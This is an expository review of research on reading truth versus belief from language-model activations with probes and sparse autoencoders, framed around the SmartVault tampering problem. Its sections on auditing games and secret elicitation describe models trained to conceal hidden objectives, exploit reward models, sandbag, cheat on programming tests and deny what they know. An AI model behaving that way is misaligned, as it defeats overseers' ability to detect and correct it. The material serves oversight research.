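Mallen and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with models they fine-tuned to make errors when the prompt contained "Bob". Probes trained on "Alice" prompts mostly still gave the right answer on "Bob" prompts. They made 96 such models from eight language models and twelve datasets. The errors followed rules that a person might use, such as judging that two sentences contradict each other because one contains "not" or "never".

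They measured success by the share of a gap that a probe recovered:

$$\frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the ranking accuracy of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers in his prompts, and the ceiling is the ranking accuracy of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so the best probe's 75% recovery corresponds to a ranking accuracy of 0.79.

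Some of the datasets test the distinction between truth and belief more directly than the addition task does. One consists of questions about whether the named character thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere. Alice answers correctly, while Bob answers "yes" if the city is east of the Greenwich meridian. If a probe trained on Alice's prompts had learned to report what the named character thinks, it would have given Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. But the best method recovered 92% of the gap on this dataset, so the activations on Bob's prompts evidently still contained the right answer.

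The probes' success depended on which layer they read. Probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output, including Bob's errors. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on its training task as at the best layer. This rule needs no labelled examples on which truth and output differ, so an investigator could use it in the vault. Whether it would also separate truth from a viewer's belief depends on which the predictor computes first, and ARC had already described a robbery in which it computes the belief first.

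The label-free probes did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the prompts, including Bob's hard ones. The method's main advantage is supposed to be that it can use unlabelled examples, yet here the extra examples made it worse. This may be because the difference between Alice's and Bob's prompts was more prominent than the truth, as Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest. However, the label-free probes rarely switched to copying the output, so their accuracy on Alice's prompts was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's.

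Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned the normal pattern of probe scores across all layers from Alice's easy questions, then flagged deviations from it. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average ranking accuracy of up to 0.95. It did worse on datasets where the models had not properly learned Bob's errors, which suggests it was detecting more than his name.

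These results show that truth can remain readable when a model has learned to output something else. But the models had learned the truth in their original training, and most of the fine-tuning changed them only slightly. In one comparison, fine-tuning all the weights lowered the best method's recovery from 76% to 69%, so the result does not depend entirely on light fine-tuning. Truth might still not be readable in a predictor that was never trained to give correct answers.

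### What a character believes and what is true

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) searched the same activations for what is true and for what a character believes. They used short stories about characters who do or don't see something change. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, she wrongly believes the pitcher still contains oat milk. That version of the story is a disagreement case, like the SmartVault's tampered scenes.

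The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" to the end of each story and gave the text to Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained linear probes on its attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether the character would believe it.

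Probes on many heads accurately predicted the truth. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Probes on some individual heads distinguished all four combinations of truth and belief, so this model represents the two separately enough for a linear probe to tell them apart.

To check whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues changed the activations while it answered questions about what the characters believed. Without these changes, Mistral-7B was right 95% of the time when the character knew the truth, but only 33% when the character didn't. They then shifted the activations in the direction their probe associated with false statements that the character would agree with. Accuracy rose to 66% on the false-belief questions and fell to 85% on the questions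 where the character knew the truth. Shifting the activations in a random direction left accuracy on the false-belief questions at 33%.

In these stories, the model represented the truth better than people's beliefs, but the text states what is in the pitcher and leaves the reader to infer Noor's belief. A misconception that many writers share is a different case, because the training text may state the false version more often than the true one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that representations of the all-knowing reader's view are fairly stable, while representations of other people's beliefs change with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. A probe for belief might therefore be less dependable than its accuracy on one set of stories suggests.

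### One slot for the value, another for whose view it is

Truth and belief can be separate in a model without each having its own direction. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The study used models from three families, each with about seven billion parameters, because smaller models could not reliably track what a character had seen.

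Their method searches for a small part of the activation that changes the model's answer when copied from one text into another. For example, if the model would answer "blue", but copying that part from a text about a red cup makes it answer "red", the part carries the colour.

They found one such part for the colour, which they call the value slot. Changing it affected answers about reality and answers about Anna's belief roughly equally, so it did not record whether a colour belonged to reality or to her belief. They found that information at the point in the text where the question appears. One part of the activation there switches the model to answering from the character's belief, and another switches it to answering from reality. Copying either part from another text changed which of the two colours the model gave, but did not bring in the other text's colour. The parts for belief and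 reality were nearly perpendicular.

These experiments used a small set of sentence templates, and this kind of search can find a part of the model that changes the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it. Steele and colleagues tested for this by removing the switches during ordinary use, and report that the model does rely on them. The result is good evidence about how the model handles simple sentences that state both a belief and a fact. It is consistent with the earlier probe results, because Zhu and colleagues read the activations after a statement that the model could already have compared with both views.

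If a predictor worked this way, a dictionary trained on its activations might have one unit for "diamond present" that fired for both truth and human belief. Other units would indicate which view the predictor was representing, but not whether the diamond was present in that view, and they would fire only when something prompted the predictor to represent one view or the other. An investigator would have to read both kinds of unit together. A search for a single "the diamond is really there" unit would fail even though the model distinguished truth from belief.

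### From one direction to a dictionary

Contrast-consistent search and the first principal component each return one direction, which may track a person's opinion instead of the truth. A sparse dictionary can include directions for both. Suppose Alice's opinion of a film review adds $2o$ or $-2o$ to the activation, and the review's real sentiment independently adds $s$ or $-s$, where $o$ and $s$ are perpendicular and have length one. The variance is 4 along $o$ and 1 along $s$, so the first principal component is $o$, the direction of Alice's opinion. A TopK dictionary with $K = 2$ and units for $o$, $-o$, $s$ and $-s$ reconstructs every activation exactly, so sentiment has its own units despite its lower variance.

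This advantage disappears if the dictionary is too small. With only two units and $K = 1$, the lowest error comes from using $o$ and $-o$, which leaves the sentiment in the reconstruction error.

If both survive, the investigator still faces the labelling problem of choosing between them, and one who shares all of Alice's beliefs would pick the units for $o$.

No published study appears to have tested whether a sparse dictionary contains separate units for what is true and what a person believes. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) comes close. It asks a model whether claims are true, records the dictionary's unit activations just before each answer, and fits a sparse weighted sum of them to the claims' true or false labels. The study uses the resulting direction for truth to detect explanations that differ from what the model internally treats as true, but it does not look for a second direction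 for someone else's belief.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), "beliefs" are a model's own probabilities for the hidden state of the process that produced the text. They are not the views of a person described in the text, so the paper studies a different question despite its title.

The false-belief stories would be a natural place to start, because they come with correct labels for both truth and belief, and linear probes have already found both in one model. If a dictionary for that model had units for the milk in the pitcher but none for what Noor thinks is there, or the reverse, the dictionary would have lost information that the model contains.

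## Telling apart classifiers that give the same answers

Researchers who write false-belief stories know what is true and what each character believes. In the vault, nobody has correct labels for the scenes where truth and belief differ. Marks turned this situation into a model problem that researchers can experiment on. Two classifiers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, agree on every input in an available set $D_a$:

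$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D_a$$

Two classifiers give the same answers on a set of inputs $D_a$, but only one reaches them in the intended way, so they disagree on some of the inputs they will be given later. The investigator has to find out which is more accurate on that wider range. She may study the activations inside both, but she may not use a labelled input on which they disagree, because the label would show which one is right. The direct translator and the human simulator are one such pair, where $D_a$ is the set of scenes that people judge correctly.

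In the relaxed version of the problem, she also has unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a benchmark of this kind, in which some inputs come with trustworthy measurements and the others may involve tampering. In the hard version, she has no such inputs from the task, though she may use general data such as a language model's training text. Marks would rather see progress on the hard version, because he isn't sure investigators will have many disagreement cases.

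The distinction matters for dictionaries. In the earlier two-direction example, the dictionary needed tampered scenes in its training data to separate truth from belief, though they could be unlabeled. The relaxed version includes such scenes, but the hard version may not.

Even the relaxed version requires choosing between classifiers. One reader suggested a method that trains several classifiers to fit the same labels using independent information, then picks the one that does best on a validation set. This might produce both a translator and a simulator, but picking the translator would require a validation set with correct labels for tampered scenes.

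### Removing units and retraining

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, first released in 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) solved a simple case that they intended as an example of the hard version. Their classifier had to identify a person's profession from a short biography. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could get every answer right using gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

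They trained a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. On the balanced test set its answers matched the person's profession 62% of the time and their gender 87% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender. The researchers then applied a method they call SHIFT:

1. Estimate how much each dictionary unit contributes to the probe's accuracy on the training set.
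2. Read examples for the most influential units and judge whether each one is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant units to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the probe on the same biased data with those units still at zero.

Let $m$ be the classifier's error and $u$ a unit's activation. The first step needs the change in $m$ when $u$ becomes zero, but running the model separately for every unit would take too long. Marks and colleagues therefore use the slope of the error:

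$$m(0) - m(u) \approx -u\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial u}$$

One backward pass through the network gives this slope for every unit in a layer. The slope is averaged over ten points between zero and $u$ for better accuracy.

This left 67 influential units, and the researchers judged 55 of them to be about gender. The table gives percentages on the balanced test set. The last column is the probe's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

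| Pythia-70M probe | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing random units | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| After removing the 55 gender units | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data with correct labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Retraining could easily have undone the repair, because gender and profession still coincided in the training set. The probe didn't start relying on gender again, so removing the units must have taken out most of the gender information it had used. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT with retraining reached 95.0%, the same as a probe trained on balanced data. A method without a dictionary also helped. It trains the probe only on how closely each activation matches a list of named concepts, and it reached 83% on Pythia and 90% on Gemma.

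Suppose an investigator applied SHIFT to a vault reporter that uses one unit for truth and one for the viewer's belief. If she removes the belief unit and retrains on normal scenes, she gets a translator, but if she removes the truth unit by mistake, she gets a simulator. Both fit every labelled scene, so she can't tell from retraining whether she removed the wrong unit.

### Deleting the words instead

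In 2025, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* showed that this task doesn't need a dictionary, by training an ordinary probe on biographies with the pronouns and gendered titles deleted. At layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe got 93.7% of professions right on the balanced set and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which the original experiment used, it got 86.5%.

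The critic also found that ten of the 55 gender units came from a dictionary for the embedding layer, where an activation reflects only the word itself. Removing only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% in the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. A dictionary that only recognised particular words would therefore have produced most of the improvement. The critic blames the test rather than the method, and suggests harder tests, such as separating flattery from correctness in a model that scores answers.

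Marks agreed with the main point. He thought the experiment still showed that removing units takes out enough information, but not that SHIFT beats simpler methods. He worried that SHIFT might have worked only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails. He saw "very weak evidence" that it would work more generally.

He also pointed out that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody has noticed, while deletion requires knowing about it beforehand. But in another discussion he had said he wasn't sure interpretability is useful for discovering unnoticed correlations. He was impressed there that SHIFT can remove a known correlation without labelled data that isolate it. Deleting words doesn't need such data either, so the criticism also weakens this claim in the case of gender.

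Deletion has no obvious counterpart in the vault, because what a viewer believes depends on the whole picture and the predictor can't work without the footage. A dictionary could therefore still be useful there, but the biography experiment provides little evidence that it would pick out the right units.

### Disagreement cases in the dictionary's training text

Another reader questioned whether SHIFT had solved the hard version. Marks and colleagues built and interpreted the dictionaries using the Pile, a large collection of general text that presumably mentions many male nurses and female professors. If those passages made the gender units recognisable, the experiment was closer to the relaxed version. The researchers acknowledge that they used extra unlabelled text to name the units, but say they used no extra biographies from the classification task, labelled or unlabelled.

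Marks replied that he strongly expected the units to be about as easy to interpret from the training biographies alone, since some fire only on female pronouns. This is a prediction, not a result, and it applies only to naming the units, not to training the dictionary.

The dictionary might also have separated gender from profession, because an SAE processes one token at a time. In a biography of a female nurse, "she" and "nurse" are different tokens. Gender and profession coincide across biographies, but within each one they appear in separate activations, at least in early layers, where activations depend mostly on the current word. The vault case may lack this separation. If the predictor stores "the diamond is there" and "a viewer would think so" in the same activation, that activation contains both in every normal scene.

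### Why gender is easier to recognise than belief

Gender also differs from belief in how a person can check it. Someone reading a unit's examples can judge a person's gender and profession separately, so she can tell from a single example of a male nurse which of the two the unit follows.

She can't separate her own belief from the truth in this way, because whenever she thinks the diamond is there, she will count both as present. To see that a unit follows belief rather than truth, she needs examples where people are wrong and she knows it. Mistakes that people have since corrected would provide some, but none that involve tricks nobody has caught. This is why Marks's success with gender did not make him confident about a unit for what smart humans think.

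He therefore prefers problems like measurement tampering, where the units may be easier to interpret. One reader suggested looking for units that would be suspicious in themselves, such as a unit for how smart the questioner is, if it affected which answer a classifier gave and not just the phrasing. A unit for what the camera can see would also be suspicious if a vault reporter relied on it. But the predictor needs that unit to forecast the footage, so the investigator would have to show that the reporter's answer depends on it.

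### Few labels, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

The biographies are a single task. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113, and some of their tests resemble the conditions under which a reporter learns. For each task, they trained a probe on the units whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 units. They then tested whether adding this method to five standard ones, and choosing among them on held-out examples, improved results.

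With plenty of data, the SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered average performance. Adding it also gave no average gain when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5%. A dictionary is therefore unlikely to reduce the number of labels a reporter needs.

To test the effect of wrong labels, they flipped up to half of the labels at random, and the SAE probe again did no better than an ordinary one. We can learn little from this about a viewer's mistakes, because they aren't random. Where the translator and the simulator agree, a random flip counts equally against both. A deceived viewer mislabels exactly the scenes where the two differ, and the wrong label always matches the simulator's answer.

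A side result on grammar is closer to the vault, because people made the labelling errors. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One unit, from a dictionary of about a million, fired on ungrammatical text, and many of the "grammatical" sentences that activated it turned out to contain errors. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and by that vote 25% of the labels were wrong. They then compared classifiers trained on the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single unit was right most often, the 128-unit probe came second and an ordinary probe was considerably worse.

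Part of this gain is automatic, because the right answer on a mislabelled sentence is the one that contradicts the label. A classifier that fits the labels loosely will therefore do better on those sentences. Overall, the unit was only about as accurate as the original labels, which were 75% right. If it was right on 60% of the mislabelled sentences, for example, it was right on about 80% of the others.

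Even so, the unit does much better than chance, which suggests that a classifier with almost nothing to adjust can't learn its labellers' mistakes. A truth unit might avoid them too, but an investigator would have to find it first, and using the labels to search would lead her to a unit for what people believe instead.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the probes for eight tasks on altered inputs, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. To find out why, they took three tasks where the SAE probes did poorly, asked a language model to rank eight units by the relevance of their labels, and dropped the least relevant. This is much like SHIFT, except that a language model does the judging. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top unit raised ranking accuracy by 0.024 and 0.052, a small part of what the probes had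 lost.

The larger problem was that even a relevant unit could miss cases. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the main unit had a fitting label and a ranking accuracy of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on French ones because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Removing irrelevant units can't fix this. An investigator could correctly identify a unit for "the diamond is gone" and still miss an unfamiliar kind of theft.

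Wrong labels make trimming riskier. One unit picked out Italian subjects with a ranking accuracy of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone trimming by label for a task about Italy would have removed it. If the vault's truth unit had a similarly misleading label, SHIFT would remove it, and retraining would make the reporter rely on whatever else fitted the training labels.

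### Harmful intent in unfamiliar requests

Smith and colleagues had expected dictionaries to help detect harmful intent in unfamiliar requests. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few units would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Their data included jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

But ordinary linear probes did better, with a ranking accuracy of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

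On familiar requests, the ranking accuracy of probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions was only 0.0018 lower than that of probes on the original activations. On unfamiliar requests the gap was 0.048, about 27 times as large. Someone who checked the dictionary only on familiar requests would have concluded that it had lost almost nothing. In the vault, an investigator who checks a dictionary only on normal scenes could be misled in the same way about tampered ones.

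Smith and colleagues give several explanations and guess that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary concepts or represent them badly. It may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as the real signal, so that limiting a probe to a few units would not favor the real signal. The same problem would arise with truth and belief if each had its own unit.

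The ordinary probe's success doesn't show that it would find the translator either. The labels were correct, the researchers had removed the misleading formatting differences, and the training data had no equivalent of a viewer's belief that fitted every label.

### Contrary results and repairs

Some results are more favourable to dictionaries. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI trained a dictionary of about 512,000 units for a version of GPT-4o. Probes trained on each unit's highest activation in a passage detected things like harassment, violence and wrong answers better than probes trained on the raw activations. When more computation is available, however, Tillman and Mossing recommend asking the model about the passage and probing its activations after the question.

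Kantamneni and colleagues had found that taking maxima raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they also gave ordinary probes a better way to combine words. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, promising results for dictionaries repeatedly disappeared when the researchers compared them with a stronger method. That may explain some of OpenAI's result, though the models and tasks were different.

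In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the dictionaries by replacing 30% of the words in the SAE's training text with dots, to break up words that usually occur together. On Kantamneni's eight altered tasks, this improved SAE probes by 1.48% for a small Pythia model and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on raw activations still did better. Masking the vault's footage in a similar way might create scenes where the diamond is present and hidden from the viewer, but it wouldn't create footage that convincingly shows a diamond that is gone.

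The same study reports gains of up to 11.8 points on a benchmark derived from SHIFT, which measures how much bias disappears when researchers remove the units most associated with an unwanted attribute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives good reason to discount such gains. At the benchmark's usual setting, the scores of two of the four dictionaries fell during training. In simulations with known concepts, better dictionaries tended to score lower when many units were removed. Chanin found that probing on Kantamneni's tasks was the most reliable measure he examined, so the negative results have firmer support than the gains on the SHIFT benchmark.

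Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, do without a dictionary. An ordinary probe favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and misleading cues often lie along such directions. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, which removes the preference and needs no extra labels. In a simulation, one cue always points to the label, apart from some noise, while a second cue has correlation $\rho$ with it. If both cues have noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the same scale, their theorem gives

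$$\frac{\text{weight on the first cue}}{\text{weight on the second cue}} = \frac{1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2}{\rho\,\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and a second cue that matches the label 90% of the time ($\rho = 0.8$), the probe gives the first cue about 46 times as much weight as the second. That is a good result if the first cue is the one the designer wants. The theorem requires $\rho < 1$, and the ratio of the weights approaches 1 as $\rho$ does. With error-free labels, truth and belief both match every label, so whitening would not make the probe favor either.

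If the viewer makes mistakes, her belief is the cue that always matches the labels. In the example with 1,005 scenes, truth matches 99.5% of the labels, so $\rho$ is about 0.99. With the same noise, the formula gives belief about three times as much weight as truth.

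## Recovering knowledge that the investigators lack

Most of the experiments so far scored a method against answers the researchers already had. But people want a translator so they can learn things they don't know. Researchers have come closer to this in two ways. Some hide an answer inside a model and have an investigator look for it. Others study models of proteins, DNA and disease, where they can sometimes check in the laboratory what a unit seems to mean.

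### A word the model will not say

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 language models to play a guessing game. Each model gives hints about its own secret word, such as "smile" or "moon", but never writes the word or confirms a correct guess. The word didn't appear in the training conversations either, so the model had to infer it from the hints in them.

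The researchers then made ten attempts to get the word out of each model. In some, they used only text. They asked for the word, tried prompts designed to trick the model, or wrote the start of its answer ("My secret word is") and let it finish. They also had another language model guess the word from the hints.

Two other methods read the activations at layer 32 while the model gave a hint. The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which turns them into probabilities for the next word. The dictionary method used a public SAE with about 16,000 units and ranked the units by average activation.

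| Method | Models whose word it found at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| Starting the model's answer, after three hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, top unit | 35% | 12% |
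| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, top five units | 55% | 35% |

The dictionary did better than direct questions but much worse than a model that just read the hints. Cywiński and colleagues give little weight to the second comparison, because a model with a hidden objective would not give hints about it. They also think the logit lens may have done well because each secret was a single word.

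A bigger problem with the dictionary's score is that the researchers worked out by hand, before the test, which units matched each secret word. Unit 9936 matched "smile", for example, and two units matched "dance". An attempt succeeded if a matching unit was among the strongest. In the earlier notation, where a reporter is $N(E(v(x)))$, the study tested whether the encoder $E$ brings up the right unit, but the researchers supplied the naming map $N$ themselves, using the secret words they already knew.

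This leaves open whether someone who didn't know the word could have found it. Naming the unit would probably have been easy, since anyone can recognise text about smiles, but choosing it would have been harder. Ten attempts with five units each give up to 50 candidates, and the most frequent one was right for only 2 of the 20 models.

### Guessing without the answer key

In their later study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had a smaller language model do the guessing. This auditor received either written descriptions of the selected units or the words closest to the units' directions. It had to find a secret word, a Base64-encoded instruction hidden in the prompt, or the user's gender, which the model under study used in its advice while denying that it knew.

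The researchers chose which units to show by the score

$$\text{score}(j) = \bar{u}_j \,\log\frac{1}{d_j}$$

where $\bar{u}_j$ is unit $j$'s average activation on the selected words and $d_j$ is how often it fires in text generally. A unit with an average activation of 10 that fires on one word in ten scores about 23. One with an average activation of 5 that fires on one word in 10,000 scores about 46. A dictionary's training loss tends to neglect rare concepts, so a ranking that favours rare units could help to find something like tampering, provided the dictionary has a unit for it.

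In ordinary conversations, both the units and the logit lens usually helped the auditor. The same information from the model before fine-tuning helped only slightly, and only on the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the auditor was using something the model had learned about its secret. Lists of words helped more than written descriptions, which were broader and varied in quality.

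When a prompt asked for the secret outright, writing the start of the model's answer worked over 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. The dictionaries helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without representing its secret. This should matter less in the vault, where the forecast depends on the tampering. Other ways of reading activations may do better. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that models trained to describe activations matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of the three secrets.

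Cywiński and colleagues also corrected an error in an earlier draft, where they had trained the secret-word models only on conversations about the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the activation-based methods look unrealistically good, so they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. The first study's training data consisted of game conversations, so its dictionary scores may be too high for the same reason.

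The auditor still knew what kind of secret to look for. When the secret was gender, it only had to choose between two answers. An investigator studying a real model may not know which question to ask.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to behave badly in some hidden way, and another group has to find out how. Marks, Treutlein and others ran one in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, which predict how people will rate an answer, and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams discovered the objective.

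People can play such a game only once, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that plays it instead. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time and often got stuck on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. In one run, the agent saw signs inside the model that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing.

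Anthropic thinks that interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data by meaning are key to winning the game. However, it developed the agent on the same game, so these results may not carry over to other models.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of agent on 56 models and found much less benefit from dictionaries. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to disclose it.

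For each model and tool, the agent made 16 attempts and ended each with ten guesses. It named the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best tool had a second model write many different passages for the target model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Sparse dictionaries helped little on any type of model.

The dictionary did help in one case. Some models had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. On the less heavily trained version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone. With the dictionary, it saw units about AI governance, asked about AI policy and discovered the scepticism in 8 of 16. Having the model continue passages revealed it in 15 of 16.

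In another case, a model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The dictionary showed a unit with a relevant label, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent didn't know how to use it, asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the agent has to decide which units matter without knowing what it is looking for.

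This is evidence against Peng and colleagues' view that dictionaries are especially good at discovering unknown concepts. It isn't decisive, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

The result may also be compatible with Anthropic's. Interpretability tools as a group helped most with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. The game by Marks, Treutlein and others inspired that use of documents, so its model may have been relatively easy to audit. And in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), text alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

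To reduce noise, the dictionary tool used a language model to discard any position in the text where the active units did not share a clear theme. This matters for ELK because it could also discard a unit for something that matches no familiar concept. The games don't test for such a unit, because people chose every hidden behaviour and can describe each one in a sentence.

### Proteins, genomes and disease

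Scientific models may represent things that nobody planted and nobody knows, but people still name a dictionary's units using existing knowledge. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 units for a large protein model. GPT-5 labelled every unit, assigning 2,984 to sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 to catalytic function. If a unit tracks something that biologists have never described, GPT-5 may well label it as the closest thing they have described.

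*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, 2025) is more cautious about such units. When a unit helps predict a property of a protein but has no known function, Adams offers it as a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism. Gujral, who worked on similar dictionaries, told MIT News that people might learn new biology this way once the models are much more powerful (*Researchers glimpse inner workings protein language models*).

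Confirmed discoveries that began with a single dictionary unit are hard to find, but two cases come close. The first involves Evo 2, a model of DNA. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes working with the Arc Institute to train a BatchTopK dictionary on one of the model's layers. One unit seemed to fire on prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside a bacterium's genome. Evo 2 was trained without labels, so nobody had taught it to recognise them.

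*LAMBDA*, a separate benchmark, checked this on its own test genomes. The unit fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. The label was therefore roughly right but less general than it had seemed. The concept also wasn't new, and researchers could recognise the unit only because biologists already knew about prophages.

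The second case produced a newer idea but is weaker evidence about dictionaries. The model Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's *Interpretability for Alzheimer's detection* reports that the lengths of these fragments were important to the model, and presents them as a new class of biomarker. To check this, the company trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone, and it reached a ranking accuracy of 0.78. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* says the classifier also worked on an independent group of people.

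This check is useful because the classifier could have failed on the new group even if the idea sounded convincing. But the evidence comes from a company's account of its own pilot study, and it supports studying models' internals in general more than it supports sparse dictionaries.

*Sparse autoencoders for single cell models* argues that biological models suit this kind of research because they can be checked against so much evidence, including databases of known pathways and experiments that disrupt genes and record what happens. These two kinds of evidence are very different for ELK, because the experiments measure cells while the databases contain what biologists have concluded so far.

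Suppose a unit fires on 100 proteins, and a database lists a zinc-binding site for only 95 of them. A second unit that fires only on those 95 would match the database better, just as the human simulator matched the labels better when people mislabelled five scenes. If a laboratory then finds that the other five proteins also bind zinc, the first unit had correctly identified zinc-binding proteins that the database missed.

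Chess allows a similar check, because the rules decide who wins regardless of what experts think of the moves. Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from AlphaZero, instead tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

### Why a measurement can break the tie

In a disagreement case with a yes-or-no question, the translator and the simulator give opposite answers. Suppose an instrument gives the right answer in such cases with probability $q$, the predictor is right with probability $r$, and their errors are independent. The instrument then agrees with the translator with probability

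$$p = qr + (1-q)(1-r)$$

and with the simulator with probability $1-p$. Each reading that agrees with the translator multiplies the odds in its favour by $p/(1-p)$, and each reading that agrees with the simulator divides them by the same amount.

If the predictor is always right and the instrument is right 90% of the time, $p$ is 0.9 and the factor is 9. If the investigator then takes readings on ten tampered scenes and nine agree with the translator, the odds in its favour are $9^8$, or about 43 million to one. If the predictor is right only 80% of the time, $p$ falls to 0.74, and the odds are about 66 to one when seven of the ten readings agree with the translator.

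A deceived viewer always agrees with the simulator, so $p$ is zero for her judgement. An instrument that is right only 60% of the time is more useful for this purpose than a viewer who is right about 99% of all scenes but wrong about every tampered one, because the instrument's mistakes don't depend on what the viewer believes.

The investigator needs few readings if she already has both candidates, for example as two units in a dictionary. Without knowing which one is right, she can look for scenes where the candidates disagree and take measurements only there. A single reliable reading from one of those scenes can supply the last of Burns's bits, which labels from easy scenes could not.

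Measurements and successful predictions both leave some uncertainty about the model. If a measurement contradicts a unit's label, the label may be wrong or the model may be mistaken about the world. Fragment length would help detect Alzheimer's even if Pleiades had never used it, so the classifier's success is stronger evidence about the disease than about the model.

### Questions that no instrument can settle

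An investigator could get readings from a scale under the SmartVault's diamond, but she would have to keep them out of the search for plans and use them only to compare reporters. This would work as long as the search doesn't reward plans that fake the diamond's weight.

Training a new reporter on the readings causes another problem. The translator fits them all, but so does a reporter that predicts what the scale will show, and the two agree until a thief leaves a fake of the same weight. The readings therefore don't distinguish between them, which is the original problem with the scale in place of the viewer. Choosing between two existing units is less risky because the readings don't shape either one, but she still has to assume that the better unit stays reliable where she has no readings.

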